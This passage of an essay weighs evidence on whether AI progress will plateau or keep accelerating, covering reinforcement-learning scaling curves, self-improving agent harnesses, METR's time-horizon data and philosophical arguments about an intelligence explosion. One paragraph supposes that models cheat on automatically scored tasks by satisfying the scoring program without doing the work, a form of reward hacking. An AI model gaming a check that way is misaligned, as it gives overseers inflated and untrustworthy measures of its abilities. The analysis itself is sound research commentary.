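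He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared several rewards of this kind, including some based on the model's confidence. Performance rose and then fell with all of them. When it fell depended mostly on whether the model was initially confident about the right answers. In *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026), the weakest model got worse from the start under every such reward. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that only one of the models tested, a specialist in mathematics, stayed stable in long training with majority votes as the reward. Even that model collapsed after about 200 steps when the reward was its own confidence.

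Shafayat and colleagues could prevent the collapse by stopping training at the right moment, which they found by testing the model on a few problems with known answers. Using only the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse. They also had the original model vote once and kept those answers for the whole training run. The trained model then did about as well as when the improving model updated the answers, without the instability.

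He and colleagues found early signs that rewards from outside the model, such as those from a check much easier than the task, can sustain improvement for longer. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), the question of when training without known answers works "remains unsettled". Most of these experiments also used small models, and larger models start with better judgement.

### Ceilings in reinforcement learning

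Reinforcement learning with known answers avoids the collapse, but its gains still level off. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how. (A GPU-hour is one hour's work by one AI chip.) They mostly trained a model with eight billion parameters on mathematics, and regularly tested it on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of the training. They then fitted this curve to its pass rate R, the share of attempts that succeed:

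R = R₀ + (K − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

C is the computing power used so far, R₀ is the pass rate at the start and K is the limit to its growth. M is the computing power at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B = 2, each doubling of C quadruples the ratio of the gain already made to the gain still to come. The pass rate R forms an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of C.

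A change to the training method can affect K, or it can affect only M and B. The table compares two hypothetical methods that both start at 20% and have B = 2. The faster method makes half its gain in 1,000 GPU-hours and has a limit of 52%, while the slower one takes 2,000 GPU-hours and has a limit of 61%.

| GPU-hours | Fast method, limit 52% | Slow method, limit 61% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.0% | 28.2% |
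| 2,000 | 45.6% | 40.5% |
| 4,000 | 50.1% | 52.8% |
| 8,000 | 51.5% | 58.6% |
| 16,000 | 51.9% | 60.4% |

Someone who compared the two after 2,000 GPU-hours would choose the fast method and end up more than eight points lower. Khatri and colleagues found real cases of this. For example, training on smaller batches of problems looked better early on, but larger batches had a higher limit.

They also raised the limit by using a larger model, letting the model reason at greater length and changing the formula that turns rewards into adjustments. Calculating the last layer of the network with more precise numbers had a surprisingly large effect, raising the estimated limit from 52% to 61%. Other choices, such as how to average the results within a batch and how to keep all the chips busy, mostly affected the speed.

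But a choice that raises the limit in one method may not do so in another. After Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices, going back to the less precise numbers made little difference to the eight-billion-parameter model, although it still hurt a larger one. The larger model also overtook the smaller one with only a sixth of the computing. So a measured limit applies to a particular combination of model, data and training method, not to reinforcement learning in general.

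Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it correctly predicted the next 50,000. However, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the plateau usually appears only with far more computing than most researchers can afford. Before that, a formula with no limit, in which every doubling of computing adds the same improvement, fits about equally well. Predictions from both formulas were reliable in mathematics up to about twice the computing used for the fit, but less reliable in programming and planning.

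### Agents that rewrite their own code

An AI agent consists of a model and a harness, the ordinary code that prompts the model, stores information and tests the results. An agent can improve itself by editing its harness without changing the model.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces them with tests. A coding agent modifies its own code, and the system stores promising versions in an archive. Later rounds can start from any of them, so the search can continue even if one version yields no further improvements. But the agent can't change how the system manages the archive or chooses which version to modify next.

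Successors have begun to loosen this restriction. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges a version by how well all its descendants perform. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions Hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give detailed results for AIDE², a system built by their employer, Weco AI. One agent proposes changes to another agent's harness. The system tests each new version on AI research tasks with a fixed budget and keeps it if it beats the best version so far. The models stay the same throughout.

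AIDE² tried 99 changes in eight days and accepted seven, which raised the score from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. Five of the accepted changes came in the first half of the run, and none in the last 14 attempts. In two further runs, it accepted only two and four changes.

The number of accepted changes is weak evidence by itself. If all 100 versions had been equally good and their scores had differed only by luck, about four of them would still have beaten the best score so far. The tests on four other sets of tasks are more convincing, because they played no part in choosing the versions. The final version at least matched the human-designed agent on all four, but on two of them it did worse than the earlier version from round 47.

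Much of the improvement came from removing waste. The original agent sent the model its entire history with every request. The final version sent a short summary instead, which made typical requests 7 to 50 times shorter and let the agent fit more attempts into the same budget. The agent can hardly shorten its requests that much again, so later gains would have to come from somewhere else.

There is also a reason not to expect acceleration from this run. The human-designed agent proposed all the changes, and the agents it improved never took over that job. Each success gave the next round a better starting point, but the agent proposing the changes did not improve.

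Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an ignition test. They used the version from round 47 to propose changes and compared it with the human-designed agent in the same role. After 50 rounds, the average scores were 0.780 and 0.782. The self-improved agent got close to its final score in about 20 rounds instead of 40, but each agent had only three runs, and Srikanth and colleagues consider the result inconclusive. The scores ended close to the original run's 0.778, which might mean that harness changes had almost reached their limit on these tasks. Longer runs could test this.

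*RSI-Env* (2026) describes an agent that changed both its harness and its model. A new harness raised its score on short factual questions from 82% to 85%. The improved agent then wrote 48 training examples and used them to train the model, which raised the score to 88%. Here the improved system carried out the next improvement, but two equal steps are too few to show a trend. In other trials, gains on one test came with losses on others. An intelligence explosion requires better researchers to produce better successors, but stronger AI systems in these trials did not consistently make better improvements.

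### The loop inside an AI company

AI companies can change the harness, the training, the data and the size of the model together. Most of what outsiders know about the results comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses CORE-Bench, a test in which an AI must reproduce the results of a published paper from the paper's code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly reached the maximum score fifteen months later, so the test can show little further progress.

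Anthropic also says that Claude writes most of its code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives the share as 80%, and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* gives it as more than 90%. Neither figure measures how much faster the company's research has become. According to The Next Web, people at Anthropic now can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, which is a case of Amdahl's law.

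Suppose engineers used to spend 60% of their time writing code and 40% reviewing it. If AI did all the writing instantly, they would work two and a half times as fast. If the AI's code also took twice as long to review as their own, they would work only 1.25 times as fast. The company could get past this bottleneck by letting AI do more of the reviewing, but only if the AI could find errors that it had failed to avoid, so the generation-verification gap would affect the whole company's progress.

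The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because its growth curves have not flattened so far. Progress in some of the smaller loops leveled off within days, but these loops are weak evidence about a company's progress because each kept something fixed that a company can change. For instance, Song and colleagues added no new information between rounds, and AIDE² kept the same models.

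*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the whole process of developing AI, including the testing, training and release of each new system. A more capable AI makes research more productive, but some of the potential gain may be lost during these steps, and the rest arrives after a delay. The outcome depends on how much of the gain remains.

For example, suppose that a better harness can make an agent at most 1.5 times as capable as its model. The agent then trains a new model, which keeps 80% of the agent's ability. Starting from a model at 1, the agent reaches 1.5, the new model 1.2, the next agent 1.8 and the next model 1.44. Gains from the harness level off in each round, but ability grows by 20% from one round to the next. If each new model kept only 60% of the agent's ability, the first new model would start at 0.9, below the original, and progress would end with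 the first agent. A researcher who improved only the harness and kept the model fixed would see ability level off at 1.5 in both cases.

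## Telling a coming plateau from continued acceleration in data

Growth curves like Anthropic's have not flattened so far, but this does not rule out a plateau, because an S-curve stays close to an exponential until late in its growth. Suppose an exponential and two S-curves start at 1 and at first grow at the same rate. When the exponential reaches 10, the S-curve with a limit of 1,000 is at 9.9 and the one with a limit of 100 is at 9.2. Few measurements of AI are accurate enough to detect even the larger gap, which is 8%. If a measurement can be wrong by a factor of two, it cannot reliably distinguish an S-curve from an exponential until the S-curve is halfway to its limit, however high the limit is.

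In practice nobody knows the initial growth rate exactly either. If the exponential grows by 10% a year and the S-curve with a limit of 100 starts out growing at 10.4%, both reach 10 at the same time and never differ by more than 3% before then.

### How small errors move the limit

A computer can fit an S-curve to such data anyway and produce a precise limit. An S-curve has three adjustable numbers (limit, growth rate and starting level), so three measurements at equal intervals determine it. If the first two measurements are 1 and 10, the limit depends on the third.

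| Third measurement | Limit of the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 50 | 82 |
| 80 | 325 |
| 90 | 730 |
| 95 | 1,540 |
| 100 | none: exponential |
| 110 | none: infinite at a finite date |

If the true value is 100, a 10% error produces either a plateau at 730 or a singularity, depending on its direction. More measurements reduce the problem, but a close fit to past data doesn't guarantee a correct forecast, as von Foerster's population formula showed.

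### METR's time horizons

The best-known data on AI progress are METR's time horizons. Researchers and investors search the chart for signs that the AI boom is tapering off or speeding up, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*

METR introduced the measure in March 2025, and METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains the method. METR timed skilled people on about 170 software and reasoning tasks, which took them from a second to eight hours or more. It then had AI models attempt the same tasks and fitted a curve to each model's results:

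success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the time horizon (the value of t at which the success rate is 50%), and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With β = 1, for example, a model with a time horizon of 8 hours succeeds in 80% of attempts at 2-hour tasks and 20% of attempts at 32-hour tasks.

METR found that the time horizons of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, forming nearly a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Because this result depends on which tasks were chosen and which people were timed, METR considered anything from one to four doublings a year possible. It calculated the time horizons without using release dates, so the exponential trend was not built into its method.

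The doubling time has since shortened. METR's November 2026 update puts it at about 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information.

| Model | Date | Time horizon | Version of the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 50 minutes | original |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | original |
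| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes | original |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | January 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | January 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week | November 2026 |

The first figure comes from METR's original paper (Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and others, 2025) and the second from Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier*. METR changed its tasks twice over this period, so the rows are not fully comparable. On the January 2026 tasks, GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 3 hours, roughly a third longer than before.

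### An S-curve through the same data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that a plateau fits METR's results about as well as continued growth. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of the 15 models that led the field at release, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point is 6 June 2025, so by their estimate time horizons had already stopped accelerating. METR had also fitted an S-curve, to earlier data, and found an inflection point far in the future.

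One reason for the disagreement is that the two sides measure errors differently. METR fits its exponential by minimising errors on a logarithmic scale, where a 10% error counts the same for every model. The S-curve is fitted by minimising the squared error in the time horizon itself, so a 10% error for GPT-5 (14 minutes) counts about twelve times as much as a 100% error for GPT-4 (4 minutes). The eight models since September 2024 therefore largely determine the S-curve. Over so short a period, an exponential, a straight line and the middle of an S-curve can look much alike.

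The mean squared error was 27 for the S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential. If the errors are measured in minutes, as in METR's data, the typical errors are about 5 and 18 minutes. But the S-curve had an advantage because Ge and colleagues chose it to minimise exactly this error.

They also tried a model with two parts:

time horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base is the ability a model has without special training in reasoning. The reasoning part comes from training models to work through problems step by step, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. The two parts are multiplied together because reasoning is useless without a good base but can greatly increase what the base achieves. Each part follows its own S-curve, and in the fit the base reaches its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning on 6 June 2026. On this account, growth in the base was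 already slowing when reasoning became the source of rapid growth.

The mean squared error was 204 with S-curves for both parts and 2,875 with exponentials, which Ge and colleagues take as a sign that S-curves are more plausible. This evidence is weak because a two-part exponential becomes a single exponential if the reasoning part is set to zero, so it could have matched METR's error of 340. Its error was much larger because Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part models to success rates on individual tasks and then judged them by their errors in the time horizon.

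### Why several S-curves can look exponential

Ge and colleagues consider many technologies that multiply one another, each following an S-curve, with evenly spaced inflection points. They prove that the product grows exponentially before the first inflection point. After the last, the product is between a quarter of its limit and the limit itself, so it can at most quadruple.

Growth can slow in steps before it stops. Suppose three technologies each raise capability by 30% a year until they level off. Together they raise it by about 120% a year, since 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 is about 2.2. After the first levels off, growth falls to 69% a year, then to 30%, and finally to zero. Ge and colleagues describe this as exponential growth with a shrinking base. On a noisy chart covering only a few years, it could easily look like a steady exponential.

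In the theorem, all the technologies are growing from the start. If new ones appear along the way, as reasoning did, they can keep the percentage rate constant or even raise it. Ge and colleagues conclude that progress will plateau unless another breakthrough as large as reasoning arrives. They say that data on time horizons can't show whether one will, and leave that question to people who know the technology. Kurzweil and Modis disagreed on the same question.

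They acknowledge several weaknesses in their analysis. They tested every curve on the same data they had fitted it to, and their two-part model has more adjustable numbers than METR's exponential. The different ways of measuring error also make the comparison unfair. They had no independent evidence that abilities multiply, and their two-part model leaves out many other sources of progress. They aimed to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, but they still consider such growth plausible.

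### How the forecasts have done since

Ge and colleagues don't state the limit of their single S-curve, but we can estimate it, because an S-curve is at half its limit at the inflection point, here 6 June 2025. A straight line from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes to GPT-5's 137 minutes gives about 104 minutes on that date, so the limit would be roughly three and a half hours.

Claude Opus 4.5 exceeded it almost immediately. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast with a METR researcher, gives the model's time horizon as 4 hours 50 minutes. This is close to a like-for-like test because METR was still using the original tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in the same month as the last model in the fit, and the podcast appeared a month before the paper.

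The next result was higher but much less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. GPT-5's time horizon was about a third longer on the new tasks than on the original ones. If the same is true of Opus 4.6, the bottom of its interval corresponds to about 4 hours on the original tasks, still above the estimated limit.

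The two-part model allowed for more growth. It stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off. Extending the seven-month doubling from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a time horizon of a little over 4 hours by that date. Both parts of the model were by then more than halfway to their limits, so neither could double again, and the time horizon could at most have quadrupled to about 17 hours. A work week is about 40 hours, more than twice that. The change of tasks makes this comparison rougher, but it would have to account for that difference.

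METR's original exponential was also too low, implying a time horizon of less than 3 hours for February 2026, about a quarter of the estimate for Opus 4.6. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. She had allowed for some acceleration, but GPT-6 Astra's result is still near the top of her range.

These results rule out the particular limits that Ge and colleagues' curves implied, but a higher limit remains possible. If the true limit were 200 hours, for example, an S-curve would have lost only a fifth of its percentage growth rate by the time it reached 40 hours, a slowdown too small to detect in METR's data. Each new record rules out the limits below it but provides little evidence about those far above it.

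### When a test runs out of hard tasks

To measure a model's ability, researchers need tasks that it can do and tasks that it can't. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, so METR could not put a firm upper bound on the model's ability. David Rein of METR stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy." The apparent acceleration in early 2026 might therefore have been real or a statistical accident.

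METR had only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more. If each took exactly eight hours and β were 1, a model with a time horizon of 128 hours would succeed at 94% of them and one with a time horizon of 256 hours at 97%, a difference of about one task. In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that it could not reliably measure anything longer with those tasks.

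Tests that report the percentage of correct answers stop being useful even sooner. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that researchers then switch to a harder test whose scores can't be compared with the old ones, so no long trend emerges. The choice of test can also make progress look fast or slow. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that during 2025 the best score rose from about 5% to 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of expert questions, but only from 75% to 85% on the science test GPQA Diamond.

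Their conclusion about reasoning was the opposite of Ge and colleagues'. Because models had improved largely without bigger training runs, they thought that developers probably had other clever methods left to find and that continued progress was likelier than a plateau. Both arguments start from a new method that had recently produced large gains, but they differ on whether it was one of many such methods.

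METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the exponential trend continues on tasks where a computer can check the answer. But when models designed new tests for AI, METR's staff found none of the designs useful, and the models judged philosophical arguments worse than people did.

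These weaker results could be an early sign of a plateau in judgement, but we can't tell from a single round of testing. Researchers can't see whether models are improving on tasks that every model fails completely or every model gets right. They would need judgement tasks that current models sometimes get right, and would have to repeat them with later models.

A company can also produce a false plateau by keeping its best models private. The public record then stops rising even if progress inside the company continues.

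### When progress looks faster than it is

METR's method assumes that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time people need. Going from 3 to 30 minutes should therefore add as much difficulty as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They estimated how difficulty depends on human time from the data, without assuming a straight line.

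They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI, while outside that range difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length. A small improvement could therefore move a model across most of that range and multiply its time horizon by ten. Their version was also better than METR's at predicting results on tasks left out of the fit, mainly for models with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

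Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted the models' estimated abilities without converting them into minutes, the points nearly matched METR's chart after they adjusted the scale. The stretch of equally hard tasks therefore explains some jumps in the time horizon, but not the long rise.

They warn that the relationship could change again for longer tasks. Steady progress would look like a sudden acceleration if tasks of one to four weeks were all about equally hard for AI, and like a plateau if difficulty rose steeply in that range. METR's older tasks are little help here, because METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest and had estimated the times for the rest.

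Repeated attempts at a task also provide less information than independent attempts would. If attempts were independent, a model would either pass every attempt at a task or fail every attempt in about 60% of cases. Nguyen and Fithian found that this happened in 83%. Running the same few tasks more often is therefore a poor substitute for adding new ones.

Cheating can inflate a time horizon as well. METR originally used only tasks that a computer can score, and a model might satisfy the scoring program without doing the work. Suppose a model honestly completes half of its eight-hour tasks. If it cheats undetected in a fifth of the remaining attempts, its success rate rises to 60%, and its time horizon (with β = 1) rises from 8 to 12 hours. If it does so in half of them, the time horizon rises to 24 hours. If later models are better at cheating, this error would grow and look like acceleration.

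Even honest results may not carry over to ordinary work. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks rarely penalize mistakes or require cooperation. These simplifications would raise every model's time horizon, but they affect the trend only if models improve faster on simplified tasks than on real ones.

Some evidence suggests that they do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete real research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight hours. If success falls with task length as it does in METR's curves, the time horizon on this work rose from roughly 50 minutes to a little over two hours. It therefore doubled about every five months, which is slower than METR's 3.6 months, and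 it started from a much lower level.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses company data to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. However, OpenAI acknowledges that its researchers may have given their agents different work as the agents improved, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If the work got harder, the figures understate progress. OpenAI could check this by giving old and new agents the same sample of tasks.

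### Epoch's index and the speed-up at Anthropic

For the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together, without relying on how long people take. If some models have taken both an old test and a new one, their results link the two, so the index can continue after the old test runs out of hard questions. But a point on the index has no everyday meaning. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing scale can show whether AI is improving exponentially or reaching a limit, because equal steps on a scale need not be equal gains in ability.

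Epoch estimates that the best models have gained about 14 points a year on its index since late 2024. OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Progress on this scale has been fairly steady, with no sign of a plateau and at most a small acceleration.

Anthropic's version of the index has sped up much more. METR examined the company's internal data for 11 weeks and published its findings in November 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research but was very uncertain of that figure.

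This finding depends partly on models that Anthropic had not released. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public models alone fit another explanation, that Claude Mythos was a single large step and the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* says that METR's data included three internal models better than any public one. A single step no longer fits the data well when these models are included.

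A one-time jump and a lasting acceleration are hard to tell apart at first. Suppose a company's scores were rising by 15 points a year. If they jump 8 points and then keep rising at the old rate, they will be 15.5 points higher after six months. If the rate doubles instead, they will be 15 points higher. After a year the gains are 23 and 30 points, and scores from several models could show that difference even if each were a few points off.

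METR says it might have overestimated the acceleration because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. It found no major obstacle to another 12 months of progress, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and had little confidence in this conclusion. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that some critics also doubt METR's independence, since it relies on the company's cooperation.

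Several forecasters nevertheless moved their predicted dates earlier after the report. Mother Jones quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, head of the AI Futures Project, as now expecting an intelligence explosion in 2027. *Quickly, There's No Time*, published on thezvi, says the shift is in the right direction but some people are going too far too fast. The companies had been describing similar progress for months, so a forecaster who already believed them would have had less reason to change.

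### Observations that should change a forecast

A few months without a new record are weak evidence of a plateau. If time horizons double every four months, a four-month pause leaves the best model only a factor of two below the trend, while a one-year pause leaves it a factor of eight below. Measurement error could not easily explain the larger gap, even with an interval as wide as the one for Opus 4.6, whose upper end was 5.5 times the estimate.

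How far a forecast should move depends on how much more likely the observation is under a plateau than under continued growth. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that a plateau has begun. If a flat year is ten times as likely under a plateau as under continued growth, observing one raises that chance to 71%. If a four-month pause is only one and a half times as likely, observing one raises it to 27%.

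A flat year would be this informative only if the test still contained many tasks that the best models fail, and if companies were not holding back better models. If spending on chips had fallen, the cause might be only a temporary shortage. If companies had kept adding chips and researchers at the usual pace, a limit in the methods would be more likely.

The strongest evidence for continued acceleration would come from several kinds of measurement at once. Anthropic's higher rate would have to last through 2027, including in models that outsiders can test. Success on a fixed sample of real research tasks would have to rise faster than it did in 2026. Models would also have to start producing test designs and research ideas that experts find useful, because current methods might otherwise level off on the work that AI research needs. Another doubling of METR's time horizon on checkable software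 tasks would be weaker evidence, since most forecasters already expect it.

Changes in how companies divide their computing power may warn of a slowdown before the results show it. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year and predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing power. While that share is small, a company can quickly multiply the computing power it uses for reinforcement learning by moving chips from other uses. Once the share is large, the company has to buy more chips to keep increasing it. The doubling time in November 2026 was 3.6 months, which is still tenfold growth a year. If companies published how they divide their computing power, forecasters could look for signs of the predicted slowdown before it appeared in the time horizons.

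## Why an analysis of explosive growth may set plateaus aside

Some of the best-known analyses of an intelligence explosion spend little time on how it would end. Chalmers, Hutter and Ord all knew that growth has limits, but they set aside some or all of the obstacles to concentrate on the explosion. This is a reasonable way to study an explosion, but it can mislead readers who take the result as a forecast.

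### What Chalmers sets aside

Chalmers argues that people will create AI at least as intelligent as an average human, that this AI will lead to AI more intelligent than any human, and that this will lead to superintelligence. By superintelligence he means AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He expects the first step within centuries and each later step within decades of the one before, and he qualifies every step with "absent defeaters".

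A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent beings. Chalmers divides defeaters into situational ones, such as a disaster, and motivational ones, such as researchers' decision to stop.

This definition excludes some things that could prevent superintelligence. If intelligence had a maximum just above the human level, for example, there would be no defeater, and Chalmers's third step would be false. A blogger who heard Chalmers present the argument read "absent defeaters" more broadly, as "absent anything that may get in the way", in a post republished by IEET, a technology think tank. Chalmers rules out that reading in his paper. It would make the argument almost empty, since the argument would then predict superintelligence unless something prevented it.

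Chalmers discusses such obstacles separately. In Hutter's summary, the structural obstacles are limits to intelligence, a failure to take off, diminishing returns and local maxima, which are designs that every small change makes worse. Correlation obstacles arise if explosive growth in one ability doesn't improve other abilities. A plateau with a structural cause therefore counts against Chalmers's argument, but a halt caused by a war or a law does not.

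Shortages are harder to classify. Chalmers notes that a lack of resources could count as bad circumstances or as a sign that the ability never existed, and he thinks the choice matters little for his purposes. It matters more for forecasting a plateau. His argument leaves out a shortage of chips if it counts as a defeater, but if the shortage means that the machines lack the ability to build better machines, he has to show that they could overcome it.

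Hutter adopts most of Chalmers's conclusions and asks what an explosion would be like. He assumes there are no defeaters and examines only one structural obstacle, a limit to intelligence. Ord deliberately studies the most explosive kinds of growth. He thinks something will probably stop the real process before it reaches infinity, and he returns to the possible limits near the end of his paper.

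| Possible ending | Chalmers | Hutter | Ord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster, disinclination or prevention | assumes it away | assumes it away | mentions restrictions but doesn't model them |
| A maximum of intelligence | thinks it is far above humans | examines it | lists it among several limits |
| Diminishing returns | treats them as an objection to answer | relies on Chalmers | allows for them in the growth equation |

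### Reasons for leaving the ending out

A conditional claim can be useful even if its condition may not hold. Someone who calculates how fast an untreated disease would spread isn't predicting that nobody will treat it, and the calculation may help persuade people to treat it. Similarly, before deciding whether to stop self-improving AI, we might want to know what it would do if nobody stopped it.

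A model can also be useful without describing the whole process. Ord compares his approach with the theory of computation, which assumes machines with unlimited memory. Every real computer has finite memory, and an enormous table of answers could in principle replace the computer, but the theory is still very useful. Ord hopes his distinction between infinite growth and other super-exponential growth will be similarly useful, though he says this isn't guaranteed.

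A limit may make little practical difference if it is high enough. Loosemore and Goertzel (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, are mainly interested in a rise to between 100 and 1,000 times the human level. At 1,000 times, they think AI might produce the next thousand years of science in one year, provided slow experiments didn't hold it back. Hutter similarly thinks that turning the whole planet into the best possible computers would change the world enough to be close enough to a true singularity. He adds that if other obstacles ended the process much earlier, the result might be comparable to the Industrial Revolution or less dramatic.

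This justification therefore works only if the limit is far above the human level. The physical limits on computing are probably that high, but a lower limit could stop an explosion first.

Chalmers also argues that even a small chance of an explosion would make it worth studying, because it could end poverty and disease or end the human race. This is a good reason to study explosions, but it doesn't justify neglecting plateaus. If someone thinks there is a 10% chance of an explosion and a 60% chance that AI levels off at a few times human ability, the plateau also deserves a lot of attention.

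### Which conclusions survive

Ord's results about what infinite growth requires hold even if no real AI ever meets the requirements. For example, a minimum generation time rules out infinite growth whether or not intelligence also has a limit.

Descriptions of an explosion depend more on where it ends. Hutter distinguishes an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes better and better computers, from an outward one, in which computers of fixed quality take up more and more matter. People watching an inward explosion could at first record the machines' activities and replay them slowly, but eventually the machines would be too fast to record. In an outward explosion, people would have to compete with the machines for resources and would probably lose.

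Hutter's inward explosion ends when nobody can build a better computer, and his outward explosion ends when the machines have used all the matter they can reach. Much of what he describes would not happen if growth ended sooner. If machines levelled off at ten times human speed, people could replay an hour of the machines' activity over ten hours and probably follow it, unless the machines had also become much more intelligent.

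The predicted dates are even less reliable. Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and in 1996 Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021, an estimate he later gave up. Neither prediction came true, but this doesn't refute the claim that machines able to design better machines would cause an explosion. Chalmers separated the question of when AI will arrive from whether it would lead to an explosion. In 2010 he wrote that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, although he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

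The conditional argument also doesn't give the probability of an explosion. Prinz (2013), summarizing Chalmers, calls superintelligence "likely, but not quite inevitable". That conclusion follows only if defeaters are unlikely, and Chalmers says that we can't exclude them by considering AI alone. Suppose someone is 90% sure that superintelligence will arrive if there are no defeaters, and thinks there is a 50% chance of no defeaters. Their probability of superintelligence is then 45%, plus the chance that it arrives despite a defeater, for example after a war that only delays it.

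People can easily drop the condition when they repeat such a claim. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, another Forethought paper, AI that could replace human research labour would probably compress decades of progress into years or months. This isn't a prediction of when such AI will exist, so someone could be confident of it and still consistently think that such AI won't exist for fifty years.

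Nor can we infer how powerful the final system would be, since that depends on the limits that the analysis sets aside.

### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that defenders of an intelligence explosion have not justified their assumptions about growth. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a meaningful concept and that machines may come close to the human level. But for superintelligence to follow, rapid growth has to continue while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude. World population growth also accelerated for a time, then stopped accelerating.

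The growth also has to be very fast. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, that would take 20 years. Thorstad notes that most authors therefore assume faster growth. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its original level after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite after 18 months.

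Thorstad considers sustained growth of this kind so unusual that we should think it improbable without strong evidence. Showing that it is physically possible would not be enough. He also gives reasons to expect a slowdown, including diminishing returns to research, bottlenecks and physical limits. In a 2022 working paper, he called the growth assumptions "scientifically implausible". In the later version he calls them only "undersupported", but he still thinks it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false.

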